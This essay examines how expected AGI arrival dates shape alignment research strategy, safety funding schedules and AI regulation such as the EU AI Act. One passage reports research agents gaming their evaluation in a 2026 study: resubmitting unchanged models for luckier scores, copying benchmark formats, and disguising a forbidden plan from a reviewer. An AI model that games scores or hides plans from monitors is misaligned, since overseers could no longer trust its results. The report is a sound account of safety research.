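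Leike had two reasons to expect such a gap. Companies need months to train a new large model, and in the meantime they could use the current one for safety work. He also thought that safety would gain more than capabilities from the same amount of automated labour, because far fewer people worked on it to begin with. Shah and colleagues are less hopeful, and expect AI to speed up both kinds of research at roughly similar rates in the near future, because the two share many tasks, such as running experiments and building datasets.

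How much safety research benefits also depends on how many chips a company gives it. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, based on half a dozen sources, that the Superalignment team never received close to its promised share. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more, and nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, then described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theory for future ones.

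The team ended less than one year into its planned four, so its end is little evidence about whether four years would have been enough. It is better evidence that the plan depended on computing power. A company that expects AGI soon has a stronger reason to fund safety research, but also a stronger commercial reason to use the same chips for its next product.

### MIRI's turn from research to advocacy

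The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, assumed a longer timeline than OpenAI but reached a bleaker conclusion. In a poll of most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6, partly because one person answered 52. MIRI announced in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

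Although OpenAI's four years was a research target and MIRI's nine years was a forecast of AGI, the figures still show that an early date cannot explain why the two plans differ. Leike thought the alignment problem was very tractable and that many good ideas had yet to be rigorously tested. MIRI thought that most of the field was avoiding the hardest parts of the problem, and its own research had been disappointing. It had concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017, and in December 2020 its then leader, Nate Soares, wrote that the later work had largely failed.

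In 2023, some of MIRI's staff were also surprised by how impressive GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were and by how seriously politicians and the public took the risk of extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become less hopeful about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without such an agreement.

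A halt would also give researchers more time, so advocating for one partly complements technical research. MIRI kept funding some technical work on that basis. But Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human cognition. In their view, today's research programmes would not succeed even if AGI were expected ten or twenty years later.

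Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She did not expect much regulatory success within one to three years, and thought MIRI's medium- and long-term advantage was in research. She wanted technical work that could support safety standards and persuade government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. As her objection implies, a treaty may also arrive too late. MIRI itself called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", though it rated every other plan lower.

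### Handing the research to AI

OpenAI's plan to have AI do safety research has lasted longer than the team assigned to it. People who expect AI to automate research soon have a reason to use it for safety research too, because it could then do many years of work in one calendar year. Anthropic has begun testing how well this works. One of its studies, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, had AI work on the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A larger study followed in August 2026.

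In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to reduce, including deception, flattery, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each repeatedly proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. The methods could not involve copying a stronger model's behaviour, and the evaluator disqualified any that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

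Between three and five safety benchmarks supplied the score for each failure. On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

*gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)*

It then took the geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score than the ordinary average does. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 16% on another would score 32% rather than 40%, and a method that closed none of the gap on even one benchmark would score zero overall.

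The leading method for each of the ten failures also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison using open-ended conversations designed to provoke it. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

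The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues point out. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. More surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

In a test closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to improve the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

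A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues don't think the agents were trying very hard to avoid detection. An AI that pursued a high score more strongly might tamper with the evaluation.

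These results are encouraging for someone who expects AGI soon, but they cover a limited class of problems. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour and a benchmark measured success. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and no benchmark exists for failures that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues warn that safety research could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

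### Research that no benchmark can score

Much of alignment research calls for judgement about which problems matter and whether an argument holds. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that handing these judgements to AI could fail even if the AI does not intend to sabotage the work and a solution exists. The research could look compelling but contain errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then train a more powerful system, falsely believing they knew how to align it. With slow human research, they would at least have known that the problem was unsolved.

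Leike had hoped to avoid this because he considers alignment research easier to evaluate than to produce. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models can evaluate such research. An Anthropic model wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimated that experienced researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

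Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the nineteen AI models, agreeing 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the best of nineteen could reach 60% by luck. But Fable 5 also rose from 48% to 60% with more time to reason, and improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability. The other eighteen models did not score clearly above chance. They included Opus 4.8, the model behind Chen and colleagues' research agents, so its skill at research with checkable answers did not carry over to judging proposals.

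The human scores may also be unreliable. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, hardly more than chance. They had about six minutes for each proposal, and a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test measures agreement with experienced people, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. If experts can barely agree on which proposal is better, the principle that evaluation is easier than production offers less protection than Leike hoped.

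Evidence from other fields supports this. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models proposed similar tasks and methods, but rarely the specific approaches that researchers went on to use. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals furthest below the human ones on expected chance of success. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

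### The case for long-horizon theory

The plans for early dates still require theory, but they postpone that work and assign it to machines. Leike expected a real solution for superintelligence to look quite different from current methods, and wanted more confidence in it than experiments alone could provide. He hoped for formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, and expected later generations of automated researchers to find them. Shah and colleagues similarly expect each generation of aligned AI to help align the next. People would then have to decide, perhaps within weeks, whether to trust a theory that no human had spent years thinking about.

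Human theorists who start now could make that decision less risky, even if they never finish a theory. They could state the problem precisely, rule out approaches that cannot work, and learn to recognise a bad argument. They could also leave published work for automated researchers to build on. In the August study, the agents tended to follow whatever method dominated the existing literature, and 98% of their methods against flattery used one established technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run, the score on flattery fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tried this only once. Agents that rely this heavily on published work would have little to use in a field that everybody left years earlier.

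A reader who replied to MIRI's strategy update thought it was too early to give up on conceptual research. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar ideas, and compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, until Einstein's special relativity made it unnecessary. Conceptual progress can be hard to see until a breakthrough comes. One could object that people remember the breakthroughs and forget the theories that went nowhere. But because so few people have tried, MIRI's failures are weaker evidence that theoretical work in general is hopeless.

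If every safety researcher planned for the earliest expected date, the field's methods would all depend on the current paradigm and on gradual progress, so a single surprise about the kind of AI that arrives could defeat many of them at once. The field would also have trouble using extra time. Researchers who always expect AGI in three years never begin a ten-year project. If AGI then takes fifteen years, they will have completed five short programmes and trained nobody for longer work. The same problem would arise in a successful pause, because few people would know how to use the added years for theory.

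Automation could also change which research is most worth a person's time. If AI agents can improve models against known benchmarks for a few dollars an hour, another human doing the same work adds less than before. People still seem to be better at choosing problems and judging arguments, which matter most in research without quick feedback. That research includes both urgent problems and work that will take decades. In June, the newsletter Import AI (2026) described Sequent, a new independent group that wants to use scale and automation to reach higher confidence in alignment. A theorist who expects AGI soon could make a similar bet and spend the next year preparing questions that AI systems may soon be able to work on.

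## How expected dates set the pace of safety funding

A funder who wants to make AI safer can give money away now, or invest it and give more later. But money still unspent when AGI arrives may do no good, and that risk is greater the sooner AGI is expected.

### A rule for a single dollar

Suppose AGI has the same chance *p* of arriving in every year until it comes. The chance of getting through *T* years without it is (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *T* is the median, that chance is one half, so

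*p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*T*).

A dollar invested for a year at a return *r* becomes 1 + *r* dollars, and the funder has a chance of 1 − *p* of still being able to use them. Waiting a year therefore multiplies the dollar's expected use by (1 + *r*)(1 − *p*). With a return of 7%, the results are:

| Median | Chance of arrival each year | Effect of waiting a year | Return needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
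| 2 years | 29% | × 0.76 | 41% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | × 1.00 | 7.2% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | × 1.06 | 1.4% |

Waiting to spend is better if the money doubles in less time than the median forecast for AGI's arrival. At a 7% annual return, money doubles in just over ten years, so waiting and spending now come out almost even when the median is ten years away.

Current forecasts fall on both sides of that line. Jurkovic's median forecast of early 2028 for superintelligence gives a multiplier of about 0.61. Ord told Wiblin his median for transformative AI was 2038, which gives 1.01. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a median for AGI in the late 2050s, which gives about 1.05. These forecasts are for different milestones, and a funder has to decide which milestone would make the money useless.

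Few people believe the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. The imaginary forecaster in the first section gave a 9% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and an 18% chance that it arrives earlier. If it has not arrived before 2030, the chance that it arrives that year is therefore 11%, and holding money through the year multiplies its expected use by 0.95. By 2036, if AGI still has not arrived, the chance for that year is about 4% and the multiplier is back up to 1.03. A funder with this forecast has the most reason to spend quickly around 2030, and somewhat less by 2036 if AGI has not arrived.

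But following the rule literally would be absurd for this forecaster. Money invested from the start of 2027 to the end of 2060 grows about tenfold, and there is a 25% chance that AGI will still not have arrived, so each dollar invested yields about 2.5 usable dollars in expectation. A fund that maximised expected dollars would therefore hold all its money for 34 years, with a 75% chance of never spending any of it.

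### Diminishing returns, AI shares and money after AGI

The absurdity comes from treating every dollar as equally useful. Grants have diminishing returns, just as extra researchers do, so a fund does better by spreading its money over time. Suppose it makes two rounds of grants five years apart, and four times as much money in either round does twice as much good. Let *q* be the chance that AGI has not arrived by the second round, and *g* the growth of invested money in between, which is 1.40 at 7% a year. The fund should choose the share *s* that it saves for the second round to maximise

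√(1 − *s*) + *q*√(*gs*),

which gives *s*/(1 − *s*) = *q*²*g*. It should save 4% of its budget if the median is two years, 41% if it is ten, and 55% if it is fifty. The date still matters a great deal, but only the very early one comes close to telling the fund to spend everything.

Funders have more reason to save when good projects are scarce, which is part of why Forethought suggested that they aim nearer 2035. But a grant that trains researchers or helps an organisation grow is also an investment, and in a few years it may give funders better opportunities than buying shares would.

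A fund could also hold shares in AI companies, which might rise much faster than 7% a year as AGI gets closer. If the median arrival date is two years away, the shares would have to return 41% a year for waiting to be as good as spending now. Those gains would have to come before AGI arrives, because a jump in price on arrival is worthless to a funder who can't use money afterwards.

If money stays useful, the answer can reverse. Suppose the shares rise tenfold when AGI arrives, and a dollar spent after that does a fraction *u* as much good as one spent today. With a two-year median, waiting a year multiplies the value of the fund by

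0.707 × 1.07 + 0.293 × 10 × *u*.

This is greater than 1 whenever *u* exceeds about 0.083. Someone who expects AGI in two years should therefore save if a dollar spent after it arrives would do at least a tenth as much good as one spent now. Without the tenfold rise, it would have to do 78% as much.

### Models of a safety fund

Dickens (2021), in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, built a fuller model in which donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. Everyone dies if donors haven't funded enough research by the time AGI arrives; otherwise, they get value from the money left, measured by its logarithm. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough, and Dickens models both with log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of high values.

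If the median forecast for AGI's arrival is ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% of the fund a year in the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI has not arrived. If the median is around 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. If the median is a hundred years away, the donors spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

Even the highest of these rates is modest, largely because the donors in the model want money left over. In an earlier draft, where they cared only about avoiding extinction, shorter timelines still meant faster spending, but the rates were much higher, and under some conditions the donors spent the whole budget at once. The direction of Dickens's result is therefore more reliable than the percentages. In the model, money also turns into research instantly, and the ten-year steps are too long for it to be useful to someone who expects AGI in two years.

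Cook and Corlouer (2022) reached considerably higher rates in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. The funder in their model starts with $4 billion and spends it on safety research and on gaining influence over AI developers. The faster the funder spends, the less each dollar buys. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so preparation achieves almost nothing at first, then a lot, and then little more. The funder tries to maximise the chance of success averaged over all possible AGI arrival dates.

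These were the best average spending rates for 2022–2030, as a share of the fund each year:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The last row shows ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different passages. They put the community's actual spending at 3% a year at most.

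A harder safety problem can call for slower or faster spending, depending on when AGI is expected. If AGI is far off, the funder saves until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is near, it can't wait. Two funders who agree on a median arrival date of 2040 could therefore differ by a factor of two or three in how fast they should spend, only because one thinks the problem is harder.

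The model also allows for a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI in which funders know it is coming. An alarm that let them spend 10% of their money over six months raised the value of the best plan by 36%, and one that let them spend 20% over a year raised it by 56%. Including an alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, though one might expect it to favour saving for the emergency.

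One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that its standard 2% yearly discount, meant to account for catastrophes unrelated to AI, was far too high. A higher discount favours early spending. The same reader found it very counterintuitive that, in a second version of the model, the most intense work began after the most likely year for AGI. That can happen if the community is growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling, but it may also mean that the model assumes too much growth.

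### What a better forecast is worth

If the date matters this much, a funder might pay for better forecasts. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates the benefit for a funder unsure between two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and the other, from Metaculus, with a median of 2039. A funder that went from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, and changed its spending to match, raised its chance of success by about 40%. One that moved the other way raised it by about 20%. These gains are relative, so a 40% gain would raise a 10% chance of success to 14%.

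Cook concludes that the largest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in the early date, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. His results are therefore a weak basis for saying which mistake does more harm. They show more clearly that a funder whose confidence in the early forecast moved by less than ten points gained almost nothing from a new plan, and that even a move from 40% to 60% made little difference. Another survey is unlikely to be worth much to someone who already gives both forecasts serious weight.

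Expected AGI dates can also affect charities unrelated to AI. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* describes another of Cook's models, which compares projects that help immediately, such as pain relief, with those whose benefits arrive over many years, such as education or animal welfare laws. In one example, the fast project does five times as much good as the slow one in its first year but a quarter as much in the long run.

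The slow project's total benefit must then be 20 times its first-year benefit, which is consistent with a benefit that fades by 5% a year. If the benefit also ends when AGI arrives, a median arrival time of fifty years cuts the total to about 16, ten years cuts it to 9, and two years cuts it to 3. The fast project's total stays at 5, so it is the better choice if the median is less than about four years away. The calculation assumes that schooling or a law is worth nothing after AGI, either because everyone is dead or because nobody lacks anything.

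### The dispute over saving for the explosion

In 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that large donors should keep most of their money for the intelligence explosion, even though he does not expect it to be far off. He had said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he now works on "AGI preparedness" because he takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within a few years.

Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the case he made in a podcast with Tom Davidson. A donor who expects transformative AI should also expect very high investment returns, plausibly ten to a hundred times the original sum, because markets do not seem to have priced it in. AGI is not a hard deadline for spending, because once AI can replace human workers, a foundation could buy large amounts of research on pandemic defences, computer security or the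 inner workings of AI models without having to recruit people. Donors who adapt faster than big institutions might also find what he calls "crazy philanthropic bargains".

He worries that new money may crowd out the saver's, and that donors' values may change while they wait. To guard against a change in values, he suggests they commit themselves in advance by giving the money to an independent foundation. He also worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning step by step from experience, which no amount of AI labour can speed up. The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

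In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, argued in an August 2026 reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, that the figure should be 30–50%. Ignoring growth, MacAskill's figure works out to roughly 1.5% a year and Manifund's to roughly 10–18%. Manifund's rate falls within Cook and Corlouer's range, and MacAskill's is well below it.

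Much of the reply is that other donors' wealth will grow along with the saver's, because people who expect AGI soon already own AI shares, many of them as employees of Anthropic or OpenAI. Manifund imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others have yet to release will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor will supply 1%.

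Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of total funding, which is too strong because it implies that a trillion dollars a year would do no more good than two billion. Suppose instead that four times as much funding does twice as much good. A dollar that grows tenfold along with everyone else's would then do 45% as much good as a dollar given now, so giving now would still be better, as Manifund argues. But saving would do more good if AI shares rose more than fiftyfold, and MacAskill's range includes a fiftyfold rise. If new giving were $40 billion a year instead of $100 billion, a twentyfold rise would be enough.

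Manifund also argues that giving now creates better opportunities later, because new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors need practice. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks the best grants today are often those that help donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time, and he would fund present opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund replies that ordinary good grants already help donors in this way. It suggests that far more money could matter in elections, since the winner in 2028 may govern during an intelligence explosion. Some donors have already acted on a similar view. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of money in the midterm elections.

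A commenter quoted a harsher objection from Mowshowitz, who argues that by the time a donor's savings pay out, humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding, and that in both cases the best chances to influence the outcome will have passed. He adds that investing in AI companies may speed up what the donor is worried about.

Carol N, who wrote Manifund's reply, attributed this part of the dispute to a difference in values. MacAskill believes that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so he puts more weight on steering towards the best of them than on preventing extinction. Someone with that view can expect to find plenty to fund during an intelligence explosion, but a funder who mainly wants to prevent a takeover needs the work finished before the dangerous systems exist.

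The timing of safety work matters even during an intelligence explosion. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on better AI. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, so under the model's main assumptions, the company should shift computing power from customers to safety mostly near the beginning. Doing this cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was lower. The model starts after takeoff has begun, so it cannot show how much a donor should save beforehand, but a donor who does save would need to be ready to spend very quickly.

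The returns are also less certain than the argument for saving requires, because an investor can be right about when AGI will arrive and still run out of money before then. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was plausible and then started an investment fund. *nightsky81's Shortform* (nightsky81, 2026) relayed a CNBC report from July that heavy losses had forced the fund to sell its public shares.

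In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) of Manifund asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. This is only partly reassuring, because a fund invested mostly in AI shares would have the most money when AGI seemed close and there was little time to spend it. If AI stalled, the fund would have much less money for the slow projects that a later date makes worthwhile.

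### What funders have done

Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety work, gave a forecast as one of its reasons for entering the field. In 2016 its then head, Holden Karnofsky, argued that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and made the risks from it a priority. But 10% over 20 years is only about half a percent a year, which by the simple rule is too small a risk to justify hurrying. The forecast did support starting work on the problem, because few others were funding it and building up a field of researchers would take years.

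The effect of later forecasts on funding is harder to trace. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy both when she forecast 2052 and when she revised the date to 2040. With a 7% return, that revision lowers the value of waiting a year from 1.05 to 1.03, which would not make a saver start spending. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a similar change from 2050 to 2040 raises the best spending rate from 10% to 12% a year if safety is moderately hard. A reader of Dickens's post thought that Open Philanthropy did not use timelines to set its savings rate at all, and spent according to whether it could find good projects.

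In 2025, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious safety organisations, opens by stating that the world is not ready for transformative AI. That statement implies urgency but gives no date, and a shortage of founders would justify the programme on any timeline.

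Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave a different reason for speeding up in a July discussion with the political theorist Rob Reich, which Asterisk published as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He said Coefficient wants to spend faster partly because so much new philanthropic money is on its way. His comparisons with the Gates Foundation imply that Coefficient spent about $800 million across all its causes in 2025. He estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic together hold perhaps $400 billion for philanthropy, and thinks it plausible that they will spend around 10% of it a year.

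The annual rate of giving matters more than any single grant. At 10%, $400 billion would provide $40 billion a year. At 5%, the minimum for a private foundation in the US, it would provide $20 billion, and at the 1–1.5% that Reich says wealthy people have usually given, only $4–6 billion. Most of the money would probably go to causes other than AI safety.

Reich thinks donors who believe their own industry's forecasts should spend quickly. If AGI brings abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need philanthropy afterwards, and the money for managing the transition has to come before it. MacAskill starts from a similar expectation and tells these donors to wait. Reich suspects that many won't follow his own advice and will leave their money in donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction and have no deadline for passing the money on. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged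 to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. If it holds roughly half of the $400 billion, as Berger suggests, the pledge is at most about half a percent of its assets.

Stock market listings may set the pace of this giving more than forecasts do, since employees can give little until they can sell their shares. In September, Stan wrote that the projected $40 billion depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and Anthropic had done so by late November. Stan also warned that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Critics who regard short forecasts as a form of fundraising make a related complaint. Coefficient has also tied some of its other giving to the AI industry. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that some of the gains from those investments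 would pay for malaria nets.

Governments have spent far less on alignment research. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose partners include Anthropic. A government can start such a fund because it expects AGI soon, because the research is cheap, or because other countries have similar institutes, so the sum is poor evidence of when its officials expect AGI.

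### The same choice with careers

People deciding how to spend their careers face a version of the funder's problem. They can do safety research now, or they can train, recruit and build organisations so that more people can do it later. When a reader asked Dickens about this, he tried his model with a 20% annual return on building capacity, a median of 2050, and a community that started with 1% of the labour it would need. In the result, everyone built capacity until 2050, and only then did about 30% of each decade's labour go into research. At 20% a year, capacity doubles in just under four years, so the simple rule would favour building capacity until the median was closer than that. Real communities rarely grow that fast for decades, and somebody has to do research for newcomers to learn from.

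In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, and gave the possibility of AGI by 2030 as a reason. For its planning, it defined AGI as AI that performs at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Forecasts had also explicitly influenced Open Philanthropy in 2016.

A reader objected to the announcement's use of a Metaculus forecast. An AI could meet the forecast's criteria by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person in conversation, without being able to do anyone's job for a week. 80,000 Hours agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy, and said it had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved in a few years. But a graduate can't work out how long they have to train before the harder milestone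 from a large shift in forecasts of an easier one.

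## How expected dates shape proposed rules and institutions

Laws also have lead times, often longer than those of research projects or grants. Legislators have to agree on a text, companies need time to comply, and governments have to set up offices to enforce the rules. If AGI arrives first, the law may still govern later systems, but it will not have influenced how companies built the first ones. The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large AI law can take.

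### The EU AI Act from proposal to application

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. FPF (2024), a think tank that works on privacy and technology, lists the steps that followed. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its negotiating position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and Parliament approved the text in March 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules did not yet apply.

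The table gives the later dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The table's last three columns are for a hypothetical law proposed today that moves at the same speed. They show the chance that AGI has not arrived by each step if the median forecast is two, ten or thirty years away. They use the constant yearly chance of arrival from the simple funding rule, so each figure is 0.5^(*t*/*T*), where *t* is the time since the proposal and *T* is the median time to AGI.

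| Step | Date | Time since proposal | Median 2 years | Median 10 years | Median 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months | 32% | 80% | 93% |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | 27% | 77% | 92% |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | 23% | 74% | 91% |
| Fines for makers of those models become possible | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 16% | 69% | 89% |
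| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | 10% | 63% | 86% |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | 8% | 60% | 85% |

With a two-year median, a new law of this kind would probably come too late. Someone with that forecast has to rely on existing laws, executive action or the companies themselves, which are roughly the targets Jurkovic chose for his campaigns. With a ten-year median, the law would probably arrive in time, but starting a few years late would make that less likely. With a thirty-year median, legislators could wait for better evidence and still have a good chance of finishing in time.

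A slow process also gives legislators time to learn. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the final Act included one. If the EU had passed the original proposal within a year, the law would have had no specific rules for the systems that now seem most likely to lead to AGI.

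### Why the EU postponed some of the rules

The Act's requirements were originally due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, in August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, and the EU delayed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original first deadline.

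The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the burden on companies was heavier than expected because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. In May 2023, the Commission had asked the European standards bodies to write the standards, which would tell companies in detail how to comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. A forecast that counts only the time until legislators vote therefore underestimates how long a law takes to put into practice.

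A sixteen-month delay lowers the chance that a rule applies before AGI by 37% if the median arrival date is two years away, by 9% if it is ten, and by 3% if it is thirty. For someone worried mainly about AGI, the EU's delay matters less than its length suggests, because the postponed rules mostly concern particular uses of AI and the rules for general-purpose models were not postponed. The lack of standards for general-purpose models may matter more. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, and it was directing companies to a code of practice that does not give them the same legal presumption of compliance that standards would.

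Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates high-risk systems too heavily, objected for a different reason. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argued that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only given itself more time.

*The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warned that the Act would be difficult to amend and might commit institutions to an approach that does not fit how AI develops. The EU completed this amendment in about eight months, compared with three years and three months for the original Act. However, most of the changes postponed or simplified existing duties, and companies have little reason to resist such changes.

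Parliament and the Council also used the amendment to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission published its proposal. The EU can therefore add a prohibition quickly when the harm is already visible, but an AI takeover might give legislators no comparable evidence until it was too late to act.

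### Governance before and after 2030

In December 2022, Siméon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, compared governance strategies for AGI arriving before and after 2030. He was responding to Brundage's argument that good policies mostly do not depend on timelines. Campos agreed with much of it, but thought a difference of more than a couple of years in timelines should change people's choices.

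| If AGI arrives before 2030 | If AGI arrives after 2030 |
|---|---|
| **What the world will be like** | |
| An organisation already trying to build AGI will succeed first (85%) | More companies will be in the race (90%) |
| A few suppliers will still control computing power (60%) | There will be more suppliers of computing power (90%) |
| National policy will not have strong positive effects (70%) | Some governments will be in the race (80%) |
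| The best strategies will be riskier (75%) | China is more likely to lead than before 2030 (85%) |
| **What to do** | |
| Promote a security mindset in AI companies (85%) | Build the safety community in general (90%) |
| Recruit senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%) | Build a safety community in China (80%) |
| Be wary of large-scale coordination (80%) | Coordinate with national governments (65%) |
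| Focus on how companies govern themselves (75%) | |
| Avoid publicising AGI risk to the general public (60%) | |

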